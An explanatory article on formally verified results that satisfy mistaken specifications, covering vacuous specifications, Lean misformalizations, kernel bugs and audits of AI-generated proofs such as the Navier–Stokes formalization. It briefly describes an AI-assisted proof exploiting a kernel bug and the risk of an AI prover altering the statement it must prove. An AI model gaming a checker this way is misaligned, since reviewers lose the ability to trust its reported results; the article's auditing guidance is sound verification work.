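# Formally verified outputs that satisfy a mistaken specification

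## What a checker certifies and what it leaves open

Formal verification uses software and mathematical logic to prove that a theorem holds or that a program, circuit or controller behaves as required. People write the requirement in a logical language, a person or an AI system produces a proof or a design, and software checks the proof or design against the requirement. Mathematicians use formal verification to check long proofs, hardware makers use it to find faults in chip designs, and AI companies now use it to check mathematics that their models produce.

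The check establishes only that the output meets the requirement as written. It does not detect a mismatch between that requirement and what people wanted, so a program can have a complete, valid proof and still do the wrong thing.

### Proof assistants and model checkers

A formal statement is a claim in a logical language precise enough for a machine to check a proof of it. Here is one from the course text *Specifications in Practice*:

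```
List.Sorted (· ≤ ·) ([] : List Nat)
```

In English, the theorem is that the empty list of natural numbers is in ascending order. The proof, `by decide`, is an instruction to settle the claim by computation. A list is sorted when no element comes before a smaller one, and the empty list has no elements, so the claim is true. The sorting example below relies on this fact.

Lean is a proof assistant, which is software that people use to write definitions, statements and proofs, and that checks the proofs. *The internals of Lean* (van Doorn, 2024) compares proof assistants with automated theorem provers, which search for the proof themselves. With either tool, the user supplies the statement.

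The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, makes the final check by testing each fully expanded proof against the rules of logic. Lecture notes from MIT call everything outside the kernel "untrusted search". A human, a built-in procedure like `decide` or a language model may produce a proof by any means, since the kernel should reject a wrong one. That makes proof assistants attractive for autoformalization, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematics or requirements into a formal language. Nobody has to read every line of a proof to trust it, even when the proof is very long. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, has 13 million lines of Lean generated in 11 days, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

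Someone has to read the formal statement and the definitions it depends on. The meaning of `Sorted`, for example, depends entirely on its definition in the code. Many definitions come from Mathlib, Lean's large, human-reviewed library, which by Hales's count holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Others are new and have had no such review, but the kernel treats them all alike. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel certifies only that a particular proof establishes a particular formal statement.

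A model checker works without proofs. It takes a finite model of a system, meaning the states the system can be in and the steps between them, and searches it exhaustively for violations of a specification. The specification is usually in temporal logic, a logic for describing change over time. A standard example, which appears in the Turing Lecture by Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, *Model Checking*, concerns two processes that share a resource. Each has a "critical section", the stretch of code that uses the resource, and they must never both be in it at once:

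$$G\,\neg(C_1 \wedge C_2)$$

$G$ means "always", and $C_1$ and $C_2$ mean that process 1 and process 2 are in their critical sections. If each process is at any moment idle, trying to enter or inside, the two have nine combined states, and the formula forbids the one in which both are inside. The checker searches for a path to that state and, if one exists, returns it as a counterexample. For example, process 1 reads that the resource is free, process 2 reads the same before process 1 has claimed it, and both enter.

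If the checker finds no path that violates the formula, every possible run of the model satisfies it. But a design in which both processes stay idle forever satisfies it too. Emerson and colleagues also give a formula for progress, which requires that whenever process 1 starts trying to get in, it eventually does. The idle design satisfies even that formula, because process 1 never tries. This is called vacuous satisfaction, where a formula holds only because the condition it depends on never occurs.

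### The given specification and the intended one

A specification is a formal statement of what a program, circuit or controller must do. A program's specification often consists of a precondition, which states what the program may assume about its input, and a postcondition, which states what it must guarantee about its result.

Suppose someone specifies a sorting program with only the postcondition "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns the empty list satisfies this, and the two-word proof above works for any input. The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* describes the same omission for arrays, where a program that overwrites the n entries with the numbers 1 to n also passes.

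The missing clause is that the output must contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times; in other words, it must be a permutation of the input. Princeton University's *Sort*, a chapter of a course on verified algorithms, includes both clauses. Treat a specification as the set of input–output pairs it permits, and write $S$ for the given specification and $I$ for the intended one:

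$$S = \{(x,y) : y \text{ is ordered}\}$$

$$I = \{(x,y) : y \text{ is ordered and is a permutation of } x\}$$

Let $P$ be the set of pairs that the program actually produces, and assume that it returns exactly one result for every input. The checker establishes $P \subseteq S$. The person who asked for the program wanted $P \subseteq I$. Getting from one to the other takes a further premise:

$$P \subseteq S \ \text{ and } \ S \subseteq I \ \Rightarrow\ P \subseteq I, \qquad\text{but}\qquad P \subseteq S \ \not\Rightarrow\ P \subseteq I$$

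The premise is necessary. Suppose even one pair $(x,y)$ lies in $S$ but outside $I$. Any program that passes the check could then be given an extra first line that returns $y$ on input $x$. It would still pass, but its result on $x$ would be unwanted. For example, under the ordered-only specification, an otherwise perfect sort could return the empty list on [3, 1] and still pass. An output that satisfies the formal statement but not the intended meaning is an unintended solution. A specification is faithful if it captures the intended meaning, so that $S = I$.

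No checker can test $S \subseteq I$ directly, because nobody has written $I$ down in a form a machine can use. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) use much the same set notation in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* and point out that only the user knows the intended set. If the user wrote it out, the result would be a second formal statement, open to the same doubt as the first. The formula for $I$ above is such a statement, though it is short enough that most people would accept it on reading. Princeton University's chapter quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." People can still gather evidence that a specification is faithful by reading it, testing it or comparing it with another one, but that evidence is different in kind from a proof. Ernst, in *Procedure specifications*, calls the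 bare claim that a program is correct meaningless, because a program can only satisfy or fail to satisfy a particular specification.

The empty list can also satisfy a mistaken specification outside the classroom. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the common elements of two arrays. It required every element of the result to occur in both inputs and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it for any inputs. Replacing an implication with an equivalence fixes the specification, so that an element is in the result *if and only if* it is in both inputs.

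### Weaker, stronger, incomparable, contradictory

Small changes to the sorting specification produce every way in which $S$ and $I$ can differ. The table shows the results for three programs: an ordinary insertion sort, one that always returns the empty list, and one that returns its input unchanged.

| Given specification | Relation to the intended one | Insertion sort | Always returns [] | Returns its input |
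| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordered, same elements | equal | passes | fails | fails |
| Ordered | weaker | passes | passes | fails |
| Strictly increasing, same elements | stronger | fails | fails | fails |
| Strictly increasing | incomparable | fails | passes | fails |
| Ordered, same elements, but with a precondition no list can meet | contradictory | passes | passes | passes |

A weaker specification permits everything intended and more ($I \subsetneq S$). Correct programs still pass, so testing the specification on a program known to be correct won't reveal the error. A *stronger* precondition makes for a *weaker* specification, which is easy to get backwards. This is because a specification with a precondition permits every pair $(x,y)$ such that, if the precondition holds of $x$, the postcondition holds of $(x,y)$. *SpecRL* (2026) gives an example in which the postcondition and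 the precondition both weaken the specification, for a method that finds the maximum of an array. The postcondition permits any sufficiently large number, and the precondition excludes empty arrays, which the method handles.

A specification that is stronger than intended rules out some results that people would have accepted ($S \subsetneq I$). Any output that passes is correct, but the specification may be impossible to satisfy. For example, if the output must be a strictly increasing permutation of the input, then the input [2, 2] has no permitted output, so no program satisfies the specification.

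Theorems behave the same way, with "stronger" meaning that one statement implies the other. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. It is also false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The real theorem is about positive whole numbers. Leaving out that hypothesis extended the claim to more cases, one of which sinks it, so no proof of it will ever compile. (A formal statement of a mathematical claim that is not faithful to it, like this one, is a misformalization.)

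A formal statement that is stronger than the original can also be harmless. Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss a textbook exercise about a linear map $T$ on a finite-dimensional space $V$. The exercise is to show that some subspace $U$ meets the null space of $T$ only in 0 and that $T$ maps $U$ onto the whole range of $T$. The formal version in one benchmark omits "finite-dimensional". They describe that hypothesis as required, but the result holds without it. Given the axiom of choice, every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and any complement of the null space works as $U$. A proof of the stronger statement would also prove the exercise.

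A specification that is merely too strong tends to make verification fail. As Ernst notes, when verification fails, the program, the specification, or both could be wrong. But once a result has passed, excess strength can no longer make it unacceptable. For a person judging a verified result, the worry is that $S$ includes something outside $I$.

An incomparable specification accepts some bad results and also rejects some good ones. In the table, "strictly increasing" accepts the empty-list program and rejects the correct sort. An engineer who sees insertion sort fail on [2, 2] will probably relax "strictly increasing" to "ascending", watch the sort pass, and consider the specification fixed. The specification is now weaker than the intended one rather than incomparable with it, and it still accepts the empty-list program.

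The remaining case is contradiction, whose effect depends on where it appears. In the postcondition it rules out every output, as with [2, 2] above, but in the precondition or among the hypotheses of a theorem it allows every output. Suppose a sort only needs to handle lists that begin with a unique smallest element, and someone writes the precondition as "the list has a first element $h$, and $h < y$ for every $y$ in the list". The first element is in the list, so this requires $h < h$. No list satisfies the precondition, so the guarantee never applies and even a program that does nothing passes.

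Suppose both $A$ and not-$A$ hold, and let $B$ be any claim. $A$ implies "$A$ or $B$", and not-$A$ rules out the first option, which leaves $B$. A theorem with contradictory hypotheses therefore has a valid proof regardless of its conclusion, and the proof need not involve the theorem's subject. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found such a case in an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean, where a badly encoded minimality condition had made the hypotheses impossible to satisfy.

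Papers define "sound" and "complete" specifications differently, so readers need to know which inclusion each term refers to. Dai and colleagues call a specification sound if $S \subseteq I$ and complete if $I \subseteq S$. Lahiri reverses the terms, calling a specification sound if it accepts all valid implementations and complete if it rejects all incorrect ones. *SpecRL* compares the specification with the program instead of the intent, so "sound" means $P \subseteq S$ and "complete" means $S \subseteq P$. "Weaker" can also mislead, because Ammanamanchi and colleagues apply it to statements with missing hypotheses, which are stronger in the usual logical sense.

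### Faulty checkers, faulty statements and unneeded theorems

A bad verified result can come from a broken checker rather than a mistaken specification. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug in July 2026 through which a malicious program could get a proof of False, or of any other theorem, accepted. In such a case, the statement may be faithful and the proof worthless. The kernel, the axioms and the assumptions about the environment all belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a verification result to hold. Running a second, independently written checker is a sensible precaution against kernel bugs.

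Only changing the specification can fix a mistake in it, because even a bug-free checker will accept a valid proof that a program meets the mistaken version. For example, a program that always returns the empty list meets a sorting specification that requires only ordered output.

A result can also be useless even when the checker works and the specification is faithful. Insertion sort satisfies the full sorting specification, but its running time grows with the square of the length of the list, and Princeton University's chapter recommends it only for smallish inputs. A company that needs to sort a hundred million records and receives a verified insertion sort has a program that is proven correct but too slow to use. Whether the specification was at fault depends on what the company meant. If speed was part of the request, the specification was too weak because it left speed out. If the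 company asked only for correct order and later discovered that it needed speed, the specification was faithful and the request was at fault. These cases can be hard to tell apart in practice, because people often discover what they wanted by seeing the result.

A version of this problem occurs in mathematics when the formal theorem is fine but is not the one at issue. One of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 is on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960. According to Xena, the headline theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. That is an achievement in its own right, and OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main result. But the file provides no machine-checked assurance about the conjecture itself, however many checkers accept the proof.

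## Finding out which statement was proved

Nothing in Lean's output would alert a reader that the code for the Lech paper proves only a corollary, so someone has to open the file and look. An audit of a claimed formal proof starts with five steps:

1. Find the main formal theorem.
2. List every definition its statement rests on, including the definitions behind those definitions.
3. Compile the code.
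4. List the axioms the proof uses.
5. Compare the statement with a copy that someone fixed before the search for a proof began.

### The main theorem and its definitions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the blog Xena, examined the material accompanying the 722 papers that OpenAI published in October 2026. About 290 theorems had Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some formalizations were still incomplete. The paper on Lech's conjecture claims the result with no restriction on dimension, residue field or characteristic, so a reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could think the kernel had checked far more than it did. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

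The figure of 38 counts only missing theorems, so it is not an error rate for the other 250 or so, where the code states a main theorem but may state it wrongly. Buzzard has no reason to expect failures there, but notes that in many cases nobody has done the tests yet.

Reading a Lean statement is much easier than writing a Lean proof. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, teach the layout with the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, which looks roughly like this:

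```
theorem am_gm (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2 := by
```

The brackets hold the variables and hypotheses, the colon at the end of the first line introduces the conclusion, and everything after `:=` is the proof, which an auditor can ignore for now. To practise, the three mathematicians and their colleagues had a language model produce two translations of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and tried to identify the wrong one.

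A short statement can still take a long time to check if its words have long definitions. Fermat's Last Theorem has a long formal proof, but its statement fits on a line or two and uses only whole numbers and powers. The Hodge conjecture concerns how far the topology of certain geometric spaces comes from the simpler spaces inside them. Someone has proposed a Lean version for Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's open collection of conjectures stated in Lean (described in *What is this project?*). According to Buzzard, that version needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib just to state the conjecture. Mathlib does not yet define, for example, the cycle class map, which assigns a topological class to each of the simpler spaces.

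The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case, because the AI company Axiom has already announced a proof. The theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which are several infinite families and 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no family. Axiom proved a formal version stated in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 files. About 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they contain the definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. An auditor with a list of the definitions can therefore skip about 98 percent of the imported code. An expert needs to check the rest, because a mistake in the definition of one sporadic group would change the theorem. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully, and considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest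 evidence that they are right, though that evidence is indirect.

### Compiling, axioms and a fixed copy

Compiling a proof can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in principle delete his files. His machine quickly ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

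For small projects, the usual problem is the Lean version. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website's owners asked Buzzard's questions about the 26 Lean files behind their own pages. Two files no longer compiled under the newest Lean release. An auditor should use the version specified in the project and record it.

A successful build does not guarantee a complete proof. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for proofs that nobody has written yet, and it can mark a theorem as proved even when an earlier result that the theorem uses still contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes this. As the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains, an ordinary proof uses at most three axioms:

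- `propext`, by which two statements that imply each other are equal
- `Classical.choice`, a form of the axiom of choice
- `Quot.sound`, which makes equivalent elements equal once a construction has grouped them together

If `sorryAx` appears in the list, something is unfinished. Any other name needs an explanation, because a project could declare its own conjecture as an axiom and "prove" it in one step, and the kernel would accept the proof.

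A change in the list of axioms is not always a bad sign. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line theorem about even numbers for which Lean 4.35.0 prints two axioms and Lean 4.36.0 prints three, though the file did not change. The third is the standard `Classical.choice`, which entered through a library change, and the theorem still means the same thing. More worryingly, the audit found thirteen statements on the site's pages that claimed more than the files proved, even though six kernels had accepted all 26 files. This is a small sample from one website, but adding more kernels would not have caught any of those thirteen overstatements.

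The last step uses a program called comparator. Someone writes the theorem statement in a "challenge" file in a trusted environment. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports the result, replays the proof through the kernel and checks that the proved statement matches the challenge. Its configuration, shown on the Lean package site Reservoir, also lists the axioms that the proof may use. Comparing the two statements by eye is less safe because imported code can change how Lean interprets a line of text, so two lines that look identical can mean different things. The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

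Settling the statement early matters because a system that writes both the statement and the proof can change the statement when the proof gets hard. But an early statement can also be wrong. A GitHub repository contains Lean versions of the Millennium Prize Problems, including the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Its final statement took a `problem` as input and asserted that this problem has either a smooth solution or a breakdown. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), which preserves discussions among Lean users, Kim Morrison objected that the input already contained the initial conditions. The real question is whether *every* set of smooth initial conditions leads to a smooth solution or *some* set does not. For one fixed set, "solution or breakdown" is close to a claim that something either happens or doesn't. Nine months later, when someone claimed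 a proof based on the same repository, Tomas Skrivan wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026) that he thought the formulation was wrong, and asked whether experts had ever checked it.

A challenge file can also be correct but the wrong one to use. Buzzard's link to the Lean statement in the Lech case leads to a folder named `ComparatorChallenges`. If comparator runs on that file, it compares the proof with the corollary, so a match doesn't show whether the conjecture was proved. One suggestion in the Zulip Chat Archive is to write challenge files that import only Mathlib, so that both sides of a dispute can see what has to be proved. That is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, but the challenge file for the classification of finite simple groups would need thousands of lines of definitions.

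### The Navier–Stokes proof and its paper

The Navier–Stokes problem also led to the best-documented dispute over what a Lean proof supports. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that a smooth fluid flow can break down in finite time, and OpenAI released a paper and a Lean formalization. The formalization and its verification took GPT-6 Astra 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

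The repository, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, contains two main theorems, both covering every positive viscosity. The first is that, in ordinary three-dimensional space, there are a smooth initial flow and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. The second is a similar result for a space that repeats periodically in every direction. These are alternatives C and D in the official statement of the prize problem.

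The main theorem passes the last step of the audit because it matches a statement that Formal Conjectures had already published, so OpenAI's system didn't choose its own target. The published statement could still contain a mistake, but that mistake would predate the proof and be in a file that anyone could inspect.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, looked at the rest of the code and found that some of its lemmas differ from those in the paper. One lemma concerns an equation $N\varphi = F$ on a two-dimensional torus, where $N$ is a derivative in a fixed direction. It bounds the solution $N^{-1}F$ and its derivatives up to order $m$ by those of $F$, up to some higher order. The paper and the code give these bounds:

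$$\text{paper:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

$$\text{Lean:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

The paper thus requires four extra derivatives of $F$, and the code requires five. Both proofs write $F$ as a sum of waves, each with a frequency $k$. If $F$ has bounded derivatives up to order $m+4$, the wave at frequency $k$ has size at most about $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Taking $m$ derivatives of the solution multiplies this by $|k|^m$, and undoing $N$ multiplies it by another $|k|$, which leaves $|k|^{-3}$. In two dimensions the sum over all frequencies converges for any power below $-2$, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary result that requires a fifth derivative and leaves $|k|^{-4}$, whose sum also converges.

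The paper's sharper bound thus looks right, given the estimate the paper cites for undoing $N$, but Lean hasn't checked that bound. The functions are smooth, meaning they have derivatives of every order, so needing one extra derivative doesn't affect the main theorem.

A second, more substantial mismatch concerns a term involving the difference in pressure, which the paper bounds as part of showing that two solutions must coincide. The Lean code bounds the same term differently. Its bound contains an additional quantity but holds at every time, while the paper's holds at almost every time, so neither bound can simply replace the other.

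Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct but does not verify the paper's proof of it. They do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. To illustrate the distinction, they ran a small experiment in which they gave ChatGPT a bad proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \ge -1$. The bad proof factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is negative at $x=0$. When asked to translate this argument into Lean, ChatGPT instead used the correct factorization, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and returned a valid proof.

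How much the dispute matters therefore depends on what a reader wants from the code. If the question is whether Navier–Stokes solutions can break down, only the main statement and its definitions need to be faithful, because the kernel has checked the lemmas that the Lean proof uses. A reader who wants to cite the four-derivative bound or learn from the paper's method can't rely on that check and needs ordinary peer review. Friedman makes a related complaint in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results verified in Lean, but calls that belief an appeal to authority until he has studied the mathematics himself.

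When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra about each suspect estimate, it described the discrepancy in a little over three minutes. They had already told it where to look and that they suspected a mistranslation. The manual checking that followed was slow.

### Is faithful translation impossible in general?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can be relied on to translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in $k+1$ variables. For the polynomial $p_e$ in the list, it defines $n_e$ as the least natural number $n$ for which

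$$p_e(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers $x_1, \dots, x_k$. It then sets $r_e = 1/(n_e+1)$ and remarks that $(r_e+1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$.

The identity is school algebra, but the equation may have a solution for every $n$, in which case the $n_e$ and $r_e$ that the remark refers to don't exist. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator should translate the remark if $n_e$ exists and decline otherwise.

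No algorithm can always tell which case it is in. A known theorem about whole-number equations provides, for any computer program and any $k \ge 9$, a polynomial $p_e$ in the list whose equation has a solution exactly when the program halts on input $n$. For such a polynomial,

$$n_e \text{ exists} \iff \text{the program runs forever on at least one input.}$$

This question is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program stops on a given input. Even a device that answered every halting question could not settle this one in general. More elaborate definitions of $n_e$ make the question harder without any finite limit, which is why the abstract describes faithful translation as "harder than any computational problem".

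Trying translations until Lean accepts one is no way out. Take the polynomial $x_1 + x_2 - n$. Setting $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$ always gives a solution, so $n_e$ does not exist. A cut-down version of the Lean file that Bastounis and colleagues present looks like this:

```
noncomputable def n₀ : ℕ := sInf {n | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (n₀ + 1)
theorem square : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring
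```

`sInf` returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The set here is empty, so `n₀` is 0 and `r` is 1, and Lean accepts a theorem about a number that the textbook leaves undefined.

The undecidability result is correct, but it has less bearing on practice than the abstract suggests, because it concerns a single translator that must give the right answer for every polynomial on the list. The halting problem is also undecidable, yet people still prove that particular programs halt. An auditor has one statement to check, usually from an author who has already shown that the objects in it exist. In the example above, one line of algebra is enough.

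The argument also requires the translator to settle whether $n_e$ exists before it writes anything. A sensible translator could instead make existence part of the formal claim, which would then be provable only if $n_e$ existed. People can formalize a claim without knowing whether it is true, and Formal Conjectures consists largely of claims whose truth was unknown when they were written in Lean. A translator could also answer "I don't know", which the result does not allow.

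The default value that `sInf` returns for an empty set does matter in practice, so an auditor who finds `sInf` in a definition should look for a proof that the set is not empty.

### When the checker is at fault

All of this assumes that the kernel works. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it, but it was invalid because it relied on the kernel bug that Lean's developers fixed that month.

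Even a careful reader would not have found the problem by reading the statement. According to the Lean release notes, even comparator did not catch the bug.

In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traces the bug to a missing check on one kind of type definition and calls it a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

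An independent checker, nanoda, should have caught the false proof, but a week-old copy accepted it too. That copy had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's maintainers had just fixed, and the proof relied on both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the episode as evidence against storing proofs for a second checker to verify. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and compared the practice to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. De Moura partly answered this two days later, reporting that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker can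 therefore help, but both checkers need to be current versions.

Lean has since made this easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that rechecks a project with four additional kernels. Claude, supervised by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent. If the set theory behind the proof is consistent, the proof rules out programming mistakes that would let con-leche accept a contradiction. It does not cover bugs in the compiler that builds con-leche, so Breitner used AI to produce a second version in another programming language. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but de Moura warns that the current method does not scale to the largest developments, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

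## How formal statements of theorems go wrong

Knowing the common mistakes makes it easier to compare a formal statement with the original. A formal theorem is easier to prove than the original if its hypotheses are too strong or its conclusion is too weak. If the hypotheses are too weak or the conclusion is too strong, the theorem is harder to prove and often false. The same mistake can have either effect, depending on where it occurs.

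### Zero, subtraction and division

In Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, allowing the variables to be zero produced a counterexample. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a case where zero has the opposite effect, from FormalMATH, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems. The problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive $n$, the terms $a_d$ over all divisors $d$ of $n$ add up to $2^n$, and the task is to prove that $n$ divides $a_n$.

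```
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n
```

Here $n$ can be 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, but $2^0$ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies $0 = 1$, so no sequence satisfies it and the theorem is vacuously true. The real problem takes some work. When $n$ is a prime $p$, for example, it says that $p$ divides $2^p - 2$, which is a case of Fermat's little theorem. The statement can be fixed by requiring $n > 0$ in both the hypothesis and the conclusion. If only the hypothesis required this, $a_0$ could be anything, but the conclusion would still require it to be 0.

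Subtraction is another trap. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and $2 - 3$ is 0. Another FormalMATH problem compares two sets, where $a$ and $b$ are positive whole numbers:

$$M = \{a^2 + 1\}, \qquad N = \{b^2 - 4b + 5\}$$

In ordinary arithmetic, $N$ is $\{1, 2, 5, 10, \dots\}$ and contains all of $M$, which is $\{2, 5, 10, \dots\}$. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so for $b = 1, 2, 3$, $b^2 - 4b$ comes out as 0 when it should be negative. The formula $b^2 - 4b + 5$ then gives 5 each time instead of 2, 1 and 2. As a result, $N$ no longer contains 1 or 2, and it becomes a subset of $M$ instead of containing it. Using integers fixes the problem.

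In that example truncation makes a true statement false, but it can also make an open problem trivial. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a misleading version for even numbers from 6 up, with both primes odd. In Lean it would look roughly like this:

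```
theorem goldbach_lookalike (n : ℕ) (hn : 6 ≤ n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧ p + q - n = 0
```

In school algebra, $p + q - n = 0$ means the same as $p + q = n$. With truncated subtraction, written $∸$ here, it means much less:

$$p + q ∸ n = \max(p + q - n,\ 0) = 0 \iff p + q \le n$$

The primes 3 and 3 add up to 6, so they satisfy $(p + q) ∸ n = 0$ for every even $n$ from 6 up. For $n = 20$, the real difference is $-14$, which Lean rounds up to 0. Karazoupis submitted the proof to Comparator Live, where it passed all six kernel checks. A separate computation with ordinary integers tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers, and the sum was correct only for 6. Writing $p + q = n$ repairs the statement. Swapping the order of the subtraction would not, because $n ∸ (p + q) = 0$ means only that $p + q \ge n$, which any sufficiently large primes satisfy.

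Division has a similar convention. A Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib sets $a/0$ to 0. This saves people from proving that a denominator is nonzero every time they write a fraction, but it changes what some statements mean. "Some real $x$ satisfies $1/x = 0$" is false on paper and provable in Lean, with $x = 0$. "If $a/b = 0$, then $a = 0$" is true on paper, where $b$ cannot be 0, and false in Lean. Adding the hypothesis that the denominator is nonzero fixes both. Square roots need the same care because Mathlib sets the square root of a negative real number to 0.

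Division of natural numbers in Lean drops the remainder, so a formal statement can be wrong even when the denominator is nonzero. One problem is to find the smallest whole number $n$ with $1/2 < n/9$. The answer is 5, but in Lean's natural numbers $1/2$ is 0 and $n/9$ is 0 until $n$ reaches 9, so the formal answer is 9. Using rational numbers corrects the statement.

### Notation with an unexpected meaning

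Problem B3 of the 2017 Putnam competition concerns a power series $f(x) = c_0 + c_1x + c_2x^2 + \dots$ whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. Given that $f(2/3) = 3/2$, contestants had to prove that $f(1/2)$ is irrational. The Lean version in PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems, ended like this:

```
f (2/3) = 3/2 → Irrational (f 1/2)
```

Function application takes priority over division in Lean, so `f 1/2` means $f(1)/2$. Li, Shui and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, describe an AI prover that returned a machine-checked disproof of this statement. $f(1)$ is the sum of the coefficients, and infinitely many of them must be 1. To see why, suppose the last 1 were $c_N$. Multiplying $f(2/3) = 3/2$ by $2 \cdot 3^N$ would give

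$$3^{N+1} = 2\sum_{n=0}^{N} c_n\, 2^n\, 3^{N-n},$$

with an odd number on the left and an even number on the right. The sum of the coefficients therefore diverges. On paper $f(1)$ would have no value and the slip would be obvious, but Lean assigns a divergent sum the value 0. So $f(1)/2$ is 0, which is rational. The repair is a pair of parentheses, `f (1/2)`.

A misplaced parenthesis can also make a hard question trivial. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures, discusses a problem posed by Paul Erdős. He asked whether, for a certain function $f$ with whole-number values, the upper limit of $f(n)/n$ is infinite. An early Lean version closed the parenthesis after "= ∞" instead of before it. This changed the question to whether $f(n)/n$ itself equals infinity for infinitely many $n$, and the answer is plainly no.

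The meaning of a symbol can also depend on the type of the object next to it. Li and colleagues found a theorem about the $k$-th power of a random matrix whose Lean version wrote the matrix as a plain function of row and column. For such a function, `^ k` raises each entry to the $k$-th power instead of multiplying the matrix by itself. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

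squared as a matrix is the identity, but squaring its entries leaves it unchanged. The entrywise version of the theorem is false. Declaring the object as a matrix, with `Matrix.of`, repairs it.

### Missing and contradictory conditions

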